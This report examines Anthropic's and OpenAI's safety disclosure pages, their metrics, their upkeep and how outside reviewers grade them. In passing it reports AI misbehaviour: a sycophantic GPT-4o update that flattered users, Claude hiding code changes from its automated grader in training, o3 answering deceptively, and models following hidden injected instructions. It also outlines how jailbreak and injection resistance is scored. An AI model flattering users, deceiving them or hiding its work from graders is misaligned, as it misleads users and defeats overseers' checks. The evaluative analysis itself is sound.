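# Anthropic's Transparency Hub and OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub as Voluntary Disclosure

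## What the two pages are and why they were made

Anthropic's Transparency Hub and OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub are web pages where two American AI companies publish information about the safety of their own models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened its hub in February 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed on 14 May 2025. Anthropic's hub is a small site about the company as a whole. It summarizes the company's models, gives figures on how the company enforces its rules for users, and describes the promises it has made to governments and other bodies. OpenAI's hub was a single page of test scores, laid out so that readers could compare OpenAI's models with each other.

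Both pages are voluntary disclosures because no law required the companies to open them. Each company decided what to publish, when to update it and whether to keep the page up. A law that mandates reporting can penalise a company whose report is missing or false. California's law of this kind, SB 53, took effect only in January 2026.

### Why the public depends on developers

The company that built a model has most of the evidence about the model's safety. It has the model itself, including internal workings that customers never see, as well as its own test results and the record of how people use the model after release.

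Even specialists depend on what the developer gives them. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in spring 2025. According to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (2025), METR had less time than with earlier models and could not read the models' internal reasoning, which it thought would probably matter for interpreting its results. It wrote that these limits kept it from making "robust capability assessments". OpenAI did give METR some findings from its own tests.

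People without such access can be left with no safety information. Google released Gemini 2.5, then its most powerful model, in March 2025 without a model card, which normally describes a model's limitations and dangers. CNBC pointed out that for weeks the public could not tell which safety tests Google had run, or whether it had looked for dangerous abilities. Google published an incomplete card on 16 April and added the results on dangerous abilities on 28 April, more than a month after release.

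Usage data are even harder for outsiders to get. For instance, only Anthropic can count the accounts it bans, and it publishes the number in *System Trust and Reporting*, one part of its hub. Organisations that grade AI companies on safety face the same problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in which seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, press reports and the companies' own disclosures.

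### System cards, safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

Both hubs draw on documents that the companies already published elsewhere. The most detailed is the system card (some companies say "model card"), a long report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) lists six areas of risk for a research tool released that February, including privacy, bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It also rates the tool "medium" for four more serious dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously.

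Those ratings have consequences under a second document, the safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Under the version in force for the research tool, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It sets capability thresholds, such as a given level of help with building weapons of mass destruction, and commits the company to stronger security and tighter controls on use when a model reaches one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that both frameworks also have a section on what the company will tell the public.

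A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes to a government, an international body or a campaign without any legal duty to do so. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for example, companies agreed to take steps for the safe, secure and transparent development of generative AI. The companies meant these commitments to last only until regulation covered "substantially the same issues". Other governments and summits soon produced similar lists, and a company that signed several of them had to account for much the same practices each time.

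### How Anthropic's hub began

Anthropic started with a list of its voluntary commitments. Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* on 26 November 2024 that the company had "quietly published" a "Voluntary Commitment Hub" of 72 promises made over the previous 16 months, covering risk assessment, security, privacy and public awareness. Anthropic asked other developers for comments, and its policy chief told Swift that the list could be the start of an industry standard.

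The list probably went up a week before that report. An archived copy of Anthropic's commitments page is marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", but its text mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025. Someone evidently revised the page without updating the date, so November 19 is more likely when the page was first published.

Anthropic launched the wider Transparency Hub on 27 February 2025, according to a list of its announcements kept by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs. This was three days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The commitments page, until then titled "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", became part of the hub. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported the change of name in early March because a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had noticed that some of the White House promises had disappeared from the page.

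The hub has three parts:

- Model Report gives a short summary of each model, with key facts and test results.
- System Trust and Reporting holds figures on enforcement. At launch, according to C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches Transparency Hub for AI Safety*, they covered banned accounts, appeals, government requests for data and reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for material showing child sexual abuse.
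- Voluntary Commitments describes the company's practices and matches them to the promises it has signed.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for building its Transparency Hub. The first was to reduce duplication. Plushcap's summary of the launch announcement describes a single framework meant to meet the differing documentation demands of many transparency initiatives. Kamya Jagadish, of Anthropic's product policy team, expanded on this in *Building trust in AI*, a post on the OECD's policy site dated 1 April 2025. Jagadish wrote that the G7's code of conduct and the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit call for similar information but at inconsistent levels of detail, which makes companies hard to compare. The second reason was readability. Standard model cards "often fail to communicate key information to non-specialists", and the Model Report was meant to be a version those readers could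 use.

Jagadish also suggested that voluntary AI reporting might inform future regulation, as earlier voluntary practices had. Technology companies first published counts of government data requests by choice, and the practice became standard across the industry. Privacy tools that companies built early on helped shape later privacy law. This reading of the history is reasonable, but it comes from an employee of a company with an interest in what future rules will require.

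On the commitments page, Anthropic describes a practice once, then names the commitments it relates to. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, the archived copy lists the G7 code and two sets of Seoul commitments. The page ends with a list of eight sets of commitments, on subjects ranging from elections to terrorist content. The general White House commitments are on that list, but Anthropic does not name them under any of the practices, so readers have to work out for themselves how it is keeping them.

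### The Hiroshima report

A few weeks after the launch, Anthropic used the hub as it had described, to answer a questionnaire on how companies follow the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The OECD runs the questionnaire, which is also voluntary. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published in April, answers 36 of the 39 lettered questions wholly or partly by referring the reader to the hub. The other three answers are a plain "yes" on whether the company uses incident reports, a paragraph on staff training, and another on how users learn that they are talking to an AI.

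This saves work, and it keeps a company from giving slightly different answers to the same question in different places. But some of the passages cited don't answer the question. One question asks whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or sabotage its models, and how often it reviews its security measures. Anthropic's reply refers the reader to a passage headed "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". In the archived copy, that passage covers security controls, outside assessors, suppliers and features for business customers. It mentions no programme for detecting insiders, and the only words it uses for frequency are "regular" and "periodically".

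The arrangement also ties a dated report to a page that Anthropic can rewrite. In the version dated 23 July 2026, the heading is just "Cybersecurity Safeguards". Anyone who checks the 2025 report against the live hub now reads different text from what the report relied on.

### How OpenAI's hub began

OpenAI opened its page after the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. Chivers (2025) relayed the story on 11 April in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds from the same report that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week. The word "reckless" came from a current tester.

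Critics also objected to what OpenAI published. The company had tested earlier versions of its o1 model for dangerous abilities, but not the version it released. In April, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a "frontier" model, the industry's term for the largest and most advanced systems. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that testing took less time because it had become more efficient, and that the o1 versions tested were so close to the final one that new tests were unnecessary. He conceded that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

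The episode that reached ordinary users involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, explains how the problem got through. The automated test results generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

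In the same post, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it described its safety testing in system cards only for "big new launches". Someone who read the GPT-4o card in April 2025 was therefore reading about an earlier version of the model. OpenAI admitted to "communication errors" and promised to "proactively communicate" about updates from then on.

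OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub twelve days later, on 14 May. CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* notes that the announcement followed a CNBC investigation, published earlier that day, in which industry experts accused leading AI companies of putting products ahead of safety research. CNBC had contacted OpenAI well before publication, so the company knew a critical story was coming.

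The timing does not prove that OpenAI rushed the page out in response. The hub was also a plausible next step after the post of 2 May and echoes its language. OpenAI presented the page as part of an effort "to communicate more proactively about safety". Neowin's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT following user demand* reports that paying ChatGPT users got GPT-4.1 on 14 May, the same day the hub appeared. The hub gave OpenAI somewhere to show safety scores for a model it had released without a report. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* connected the release with the hub and discussed the new page in the context of the earlier criticism. Any or all of these factors could have determined the date.

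### What OpenAI promised and what it disclaimed

A system card gives a model's safety results at launch. OpenAI's main promise for its new page, the *Safety evaluations hub*, was to keep those results up to date. The company said that it could now share results "on an ongoing basis" and would update the page "periodically", but it set no interval. OpenAI took the tests from its system cards. For example, the card it published for o3 and o4-mini in April has the same two hallucination tests. Besides the prospect of new results after launch, the hub added a comparison between models.

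At its opening the page covered four kinds of test, all on text:

| Test | What OpenAI checked |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Whether the model refuses requests that break OpenAI's rules, without also refusing harmless ones |
| Jailbreaks | Whether it holds out against prompts written to get around its safety training |
| Hallucinations | How often it gets facts wrong |
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether it obeys OpenAI's own instructions over a software developer's, and a developer's over a user's |

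OpenAI called the results "a subset" of its safety tests and "a snapshot", wrote that they did not reflect its full safety efforts, and referred readers to its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments for a fuller view. It also warned that a test no longer distinguishes between models once they score close to perfect, which it calls saturation, and said it would keep changing its methods for this reason. Saturation is a real measurement problem, but the warning also left OpenAI free to retire any test on the page when it saw fit. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* objected more broadly at launch that, because OpenAI runs the tests and picks which results to show, nothing guarantees that the public will hear of every problem.

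None of the hub's four tests measured sycophancy, the fault that had just forced OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update. Even if the hub had existed in April with every score up to date, it would not have warned readers about that update. The tests also did not measure the dangerous abilities at the centre of the worry about rushed testing, such as helping with biological weapons. Those results stayed in the system cards.

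## What the pages disclose and how they have been kept up

### Bans, appeals and child-safety reports

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans amount to about 11% of appeals and about 0.4% of all bans in the period. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous half-year, so bans rose almost eightfold.

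The 0.4% counts only bans that were reversed on appeal, so it leaves out wrong bans that nobody appealed. Anthropic received only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans. If 11% of all bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That is probably too high, because people who feel wrongly banned are more likely to appeal than people who run fake accounts. The true error rate could be almost anywhere between 0.4% and 11%. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from 2025.

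The eightfold rise is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have gained users, attracted more fake accounts, improved its detection or tightened its rules. It does not publish its total number of accounts, so outsiders cannot work out what share it bans. It also gives no reasons for the bans. Possible grounds include breaking its rules on harmful use, its commercial terms or its policy on which countries it serves, so someone who asked for help with a weapon and someone who signed up from an unsupported country would each add one to the total.

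The child-safety figures are more informative because Anthropic sorts them by how it found the material. It sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from software that looks for uncatalogued images, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. These categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not explain the other 254 reports.

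### Anthropic's model summaries

By October 2026, Anthropic's Model Report had 19 summaries, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The three newest all cover the dangerous abilities in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Otherwise Anthropic chose different tests for each, although it released the three models within about a month of each other:

| Model | Release | Other tests in the summary |
|---|---|---|
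| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Conversations about disordered eating; attempts to break out of a closed-off computer environment |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Political even-handedness; honesty |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Questions about elections; harmful tasks for agents; resistance to hidden instructions |

This limits what a reader can compare. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides. The model treated both sides with similar care in 97.9% of pairs, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5. Someone choosing between Sonnet 5.5 and the cheaper Haiku 5.5 for a news site would also want Haiku's score, but would have to look for it in the system card. The summaries do compare several Claude models, though only on the tests Anthropic picked.

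Anthropic publishes results that count against its models. Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions than Sonnet 5, and under pressure it was more likely to say something it believed to be false. Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse about 16% of harmful coding requests. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers who hid instructions in the material it read succeeded within 15 attempts in 24.4% of cases. When shown a photo of a user's body, Opus 5.5 sometimes commented on whether the person's waist was slim enough for modelling. Anthropic also reports that, during some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated system that graded its work.

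Readers can find other unfavourable results only by comparing two summaries. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 refused 88.39% of harmful tasks while controlling a computer. It left this test out of the Opus 5.5 summary, but the Haiku 5.5 summary lists Opus 5.5's score as 79.5%. Both tests cover surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The newer one has 112 tasks, and refusing 99 of 112 would give 88.39%, so Anthropic may well have used the same set. If so, its Opus models became less likely to refuse such tasks over ten months.

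Some scores for the same model differ between summaries. Haiku 4.5 refused 69.4% of harmful coding requests according to its own summary, but 66.6% according to the one for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic does not say whether it changed the tasks or the grading.

### What changed in the summaries

Anthropic now gives fewer basic facts about each model. In the version of 3 June 2025, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 under twelve headings. The Sonnet 5.5 summary has eight. Anthropic dropped these four:

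- where customers can use the model
- a link to guidance for developers
- the hardware and software used to build it
- the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the model knows little about events

All four still appeared for Opus 5 in July 2026 but disappeared with the September releases. Of these, ordinary users are most likely to miss the knowledge cutoff, because it helps them judge when to distrust the model on recent news.

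The description of training data has also become vaguer. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave a date for the web data and mentioned paid contractors and users who had opted in. For Sonnet 5.5, it lists public and private datasets and "other sources", gives no date, and says the data "may also include" some user data.

Anthropic's explanations of its tests have improved. In June 2025 it reported that Opus 4 with safeguards scored 89% at preventing attacks by hidden instructions, but not how many attacks it had tried. For Haiku 5.5, it explains that it ran each of the coding test's 61 harmful requests ten times, and it cites section 5.1.1 of the system card, so readers can judge how solid the result is and look up the rest.

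On biological weapons, however, the newer summaries have fewer numbers. The 2025 summary described a trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire such a weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic writes that Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests but does not give the scores.

### How Anthropic has kept its hub up

Anthropic has updated the enforcement figures every six months. It had posted the January to June 2026 figures by 23 July, about three weeks after the period ended. It also links to archived reports, which go back to the second half of 2024 for bans and child safety and to the first half of 2024 for government requests for data. In the July 2026 version, the newest report on government requests still covered the second half of 2025.

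The hub's Model Report page has usually kept pace with releases. It is dated 2 October 2026 and includes Haiku 5.5, a model released that month. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and a copy of the page stored 19 days later, on 28 November, has no summary of either.

Anthropic also edits old summaries without marking the changes. In June 2025 it gave March 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for the Claude 4 models. It now gives March 2025 as the end of the training data and January 2025 as the date through which the models' knowledge is reliable. The correction is useful, but the page has only a single date at the top and no list of revisions, so readers need an older copy to see what changed.

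Anthropic's hub also contains some errors. Anthropic attributes the results for Sonnet 5 to the "Claude 4.8 system card", which belongs to another model. The coding section of the Fable 5.1 summary opens with a passage about Mythos 5's performance in simulated influence campaigns. The same passage appears in the Mythos 5 summary, where it makes sense. Anthropic built the page for non-specialists, who are the least likely to notice such mistakes.

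### What OpenAI's scores measured

For disallowed content, an automatic grader on OpenAI's hub produced two scores. The first, *not_unsafe*, is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's content rules. A model could get full marks on this score by refusing every request. The second, *not_overrefuse*, is the share of harmless requests that the model helps with. OpenAI's example of a harmless request is to translate the sentence "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish.

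OpenAI measured hallucinations with SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about real people. The models could not search the web. OpenAI reported both accuracy and the hallucination rate because a model can also decline to answer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, the small model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of questions right and hallucinated on 26%, while the older o4-mini got 24% right and hallucinated on 75%. The hallucination rates differed so much because gpt-5-thinking-mini left about half the questions unanswered, while o4-mini answered almost all of them.

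The jailbreak tests used human-written prompts and StrongReject, an academic collection of known attack techniques. For StrongReject, OpenAI reported *goodness@0.1*, which measures how safe a model is against the most effective 10% of techniques for each prompt. If there are 20 techniques, only the two most effective against each harmful request count. A model that resists 18 of the 20 on every request has an average of 0.90, but its goodness@0.1 is zero because the two that count both succeed. The measure suits the threat because an attacker can keep trying techniques until one works.

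The instruction tests gave the model two conflicting instructions, and it passed if it obeyed the one with higher priority. OpenAI calls its own instructions system messages. In one version, the model had to act as a maths tutor and not reveal the solution, even when a student tried to trick it.

eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025) gives the range of scores across OpenAI's models at launch:

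| Test | Measure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | not_unsafe | About 0.99 for most models |
| Disallowed content | not_overrefuse | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Jailbreaks, StrongReject | goodness@0.1 | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| Jailbreaks, written by people | Resistance to attack | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 0.17 to 0.70 |
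| PersonQA | Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| System against user | Obeyed the system message | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Developer against user | Obeyed the developer | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| System against developer | Obeyed the system message | 0.55 to 0.93 |

The models did poorly when user and developer instructions conflicted. Even the best model followed the user over the developer in almost a quarter of cases, and the worst did so in 85%. This matters to any business that relies on its own instructions to keep a product built on these models within limits.

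eWEEK concluded from the jailbreak scores that the models were robust against manual attacks but vulnerable to automated ones. The scores do not support this. OpenAI defined goodness@0.1 only for StrongReject, where it counted just the strongest attacks on each prompt. If it used an ordinary average for the prompts written by people, those scores would be higher even if the attacks were equally good.

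Outsiders could not repeat most of the tests. According to slides dated 20 May 2025 for a seminar at Seoul National University, OpenAI had released SimpleQA but not PersonQA, and it had not published the details of its tests for disallowed content.

### Saturation

The highest scores on the hub were the least useful for comparing models. Most models already scored about 0.99 on not_unsafe. On a set of 1,000 requests, scores of 0.990 and 0.993 would differ by three answers, which could easily be chance.

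In August 2025 OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that its standard set of disallowed requests had become "relatively saturated" and that it planned to stop publishing it soon. The set's replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of longer conversations that resemble real use.

OpenAI deliberately made the new tests hard. It said in the GPT-5.4 card that it had built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average use. The scores therefore cannot be compared directly with the older ones, since a drop from 0.99 may only mean that the questions got harder. A test built from one model's failures will also tend to favour its successor, even if the successor makes just as many mistakes elsewhere.

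Anthropic has also encountered saturation. For Opus 4.6, it wrote a harder set of harmful requests in which the bad intent was less obvious, and the model still responded safely to more than 99% of them.

Saturation is more worrying in tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score means the test can no longer rule out a danger. Opus 4.6 reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague within three months, and all of them thought it could not. They know the work well, but outsiders cannot check their opinion as they might check a test score. By September 2026 Anthropic had another measure, based on engineering problems its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic puts the score of a model that could stand in for its researchers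 at 85%.

### What happened to OpenAI's page

OpenAI must have revised the hub at least once after launch, though the surviving copies do not show how often or when. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an independent tutorial stored in February 2026, describes Production Benchmarks on the page and a note that the standard set was largely saturated. Neither is in the May 2025 text, and OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks only that summer. A third-party copy of the hub, also stored in February 2026, still reads "Last updated: May 14, 2025", but it is probably an older version of the page.

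OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still listed the Safety Evaluations Hub as part of the company's safety work in October 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to company web pages, captured OpenAI's main safety page on 2 June and 19 August 2026. Both versions link to a newer site, the deployment safety hub, and neither mentions the Safety Evaluations Hub. The list of safety work in OpenAI's *Research and releases*, as stored in late November, does not mention it either.

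OpenAI does not state on *Deployment safety*, the front page of its newer site, that the site replaced the Safety Evaluations Hub. In practice, the site has taken over from the hub in showing how released models perform. It is organised differently, and in November 2026 its front page was a list of system cards and updates, with no table comparing models.

### What the change lost and gained

The main loss is the old hub's side-by-side comparison of many models. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI mostly compares each new model with the one it replaced: gpt-5-thinking with o3, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. To follow a longer trend, a reader has to go from card to card, and the numbers may not match. OpenAI takes its scores for older models from the latest versions of those models, so the scores can differ from those it published at launch.

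The metrics also changed. On the hub, no model scored above 0.85 on StrongReject. In the GPT-5 card, GPT-4o scores between 0.937 and 0.981 on attacks from the same collection. OpenAI may have tested a newer version of GPT-4o on different requests, but it had also switched from goodness@0.1 to plain not_unsafe. A reader who missed the change in metric would think GPT-4o had become much safer.

The card does not update two of the weaker results from the hub's launch. OpenAI reports no over-refusal score in the section on disallowed content. It also cut the instruction tests to two, on protecting a secret and a forbidden phrase, and dropped the tests of direct conflicts between developer and user. It did admit that gpt-5-main had got worse on the remaining two tests, and promised a fix.

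System cards can include more kinds of test than the hub, along with explanations of the results. The GPT-5 card covers deception and sycophancy, which was not on the hub at launch. On sycophancy, where lower is better, gpt-5-main scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145. When OpenAI tested deception by removing the images from questions about charts, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. Where gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on disallowed content, OpenAI says in the card which differences were probably noise and which were real, information that a table of scores alone would not include.

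OpenAI has also continued to publish results after launch, which was the old hub's main purpose. In an addendum to the GPT-5 card, it compared the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one it launched on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It published new safety results for an updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026 and further updates for its GPT-6 models in October. It had published no such results for the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw in April 2025.

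## How outside reviewers rate the companies' disclosure

Outside reviewers have scored AI companies, their policies and their models, but none of the four reviews described here scores either hub. Anthropic's hub appears only as a source, when a reviewer looks up a figure there or Anthropic answers a question by linking to it.

### Safety practices as a whole

The newest of the four is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sorted it into six domains. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, which both Anthropic and OpenAI answered. Outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

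| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) |

These were the two highest overall scores. OpenAI fell 0.02 points short of the 2.3 needed to keep its C+ from the previous edition, though the institute still calls the result a C+ in one place in its text.

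Information sharing is the domain closest to what the hubs do. Anthropic did better there than OpenAI, partly because it publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, while OpenAI does not publish its own. System prompts are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Both companies publish long documents on how they want their models to behave.

But several of the ten indicators in this domain have little to do with information about models. They cover a company's stance on AI laws, whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for its connection to a political fundraising group. Because each expert could weigh the indicators freely and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between B+ and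 B- comes from disclosure rather than politics.

The institute used Anthropic's hub as evidence on incident reporting. It told the experts which enforcement figures the hub included, but not how complete those figures were or what they showed about safety.

### Answering a survey with a link

Anthropic cited its hub three times in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). When asked whether it had a whistleblowing policy and whether that policy was public, Anthropic pointed to the hub's passage on monitoring models after release and said it expected to share more soon. It also cited the hub in its answers about outside testing and emergency response.

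By the 2026 survey, Anthropic had published a policy for staff who report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On outside testing, it still referred the Future of Life Institute to its system cards and the hub's commitments page, and named one tester for cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute. The survey also asked whether testers had financial ties to the company and whether they finished testing before staff began using the model widely. The Future of Life Institute recorded both points as "not specified" for Anthropic, and the hub's general page about company practices was unlikely to answer such questions about one model.

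OpenAI gave fuller answers than Anthropic, and disclosed that GPT-5.5 was already in broad use inside the company before outside testers finished their work on it. The reviewers criticised this, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Anthropic may have done the same or better, but it gave reviewers nothing specific to criticise. A company can therefore lose marks for disclosing a weakness that a competitor has but does not disclose.

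### How the companies build their models

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, looked more narrowly at what companies disclose. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as Claude and those behind ChatGPT. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on matters such as training data, computing power, and how people use the model. Anthropic scored 46, down from 51 in 2024, and OpenAI scored 35, down from 49. The average across all companies fell from 58 to about 40.

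Stanford's institute for human-centered AI announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but the scores are weaker evidence of a decline than they look. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project page of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the team scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. It also added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet, so a company could have published as much as in 2024 and still lost points. The changes to the indicators might explain Anthropic's five-point drop, but they are a less convincing explanation for OpenAI, which faced the same changes and lost 14 points.

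Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI, which reported on o3, among seven companies that submitted their own reports. The Stanford team prepared the report on Anthropic's Claude 4. This difference should have helped OpenAI if it helped either company, because a company knows best where its own information is.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how a company's statement becomes a score. Indicator 13 asks what methods the developer uses to process the data it has gathered before training a model on it. The evidence was a sentence from the Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic said it had used several methods of cleaning and filtering data, "including deduplication and classification". A company earns the point only if it discloses all its methods. The scorers gave Anthropic zero for two reasons:

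- The word "including" left it unclear whether there were other methods.
- "Cleaning" and "filtering" are so broad that each could cover many different steps.

The reviewers' example of a good answer lists six steps, including removing leftover web-page code, keeping only English text and removing material that also appears in the tests.

Each indicator is all or nothing, so a partial answer scores zero, the same as a refusal. The next indicator is for disclosing the purpose of each method. Anthropic's recorded answer is that this is proprietary, and it also scored zero. Anthropic earned only three of the first 18 points, all of which concern data. The evidence for those 18 came from the system card, help pages and legal documents, not the Transparency Hub.

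This is expected, since Anthropic's hub has only a few lines on training data and OpenAI's old hub had none. A company could publish all its safety scores and still do badly on this part of the index, so a low total does not mean it hides its safety results.

### Promises and whether companies keep them

Anthropic's commitments page leaves readers to judge whether the company has kept its promises. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues examined this for 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic, while the average was only a little over half.

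The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero, meaning the researchers found no public evidence of it. A company with excellent security that said little about it to avoid helping attackers could get the same score as a company with no security.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. No company scored above 35% overall. Scores were higher for transparency about evaluation results, where Anthropic got 77% and OpenAI got 64%.

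Those two percentages rate the companies' written commitments, so they would not change if a company failed to publish results it had promised. For example, OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a safety report could not affect a score based on the text of its framework.

The 77% applies to an older version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version replaced some binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic announced that revision, but companies can also change a framework without saying so, and *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure such changes.

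### Whether the published claims are true

Most of these scores would stay the same if a company's statements were false. Anthropic got a point in the Transparency Index for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explaining how websites can opt out. Under Stanford CRFM's definition of the indicator, disclosure is enough to earn the point, so scorers did not have to test whether the crawler skips websites that opt out.

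The Future of Life Institute writes that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". The main exception is the domain on current harms, which draws on safety tests that outside researchers designed, including several tests from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety. Outsiders can run such tests on released models, but they have no similar way to check how a model behaved before the company added safeguards.

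One of the institute's indicators is whether a company pays independent experts to verify its tests for dangerous abilities and to judge whether it has interpreted the results fairly. The institute lists all nine companies as "Not Mentioned" on this indicator.

### What outside testers can publish

Companies let outsiders run their own tests before a release. This is weaker than an audit because the testers produce new results rather than check the company's. It can still expose a problem the company missed or played down, if the public hears about it.

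OpenAI reported more outside testing than Anthropic. Its testers for GPT-5.5 included the American and British government institutes and three specialist groups: Apollo Research for deception, SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cyberattacks. At least one tester had access to the model for more than two weeks. Some could use versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes excerpts of the findings, which it agrees on or writes with the testers, "with OpenAI having the final say for what content goes in System Cards". Testers have signed confidentiality agreements, so they need OpenAI's approval to publish their own accounts of work done before release. Once the model is public, they can test it again and publish those results without approval.

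OpenAI had described its outside testing more reassuringly in November 2025, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. It said there that payment never depends on the result, and it presented its review of testers' publications as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the survey, it named only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and gives them free use of its models for testing.

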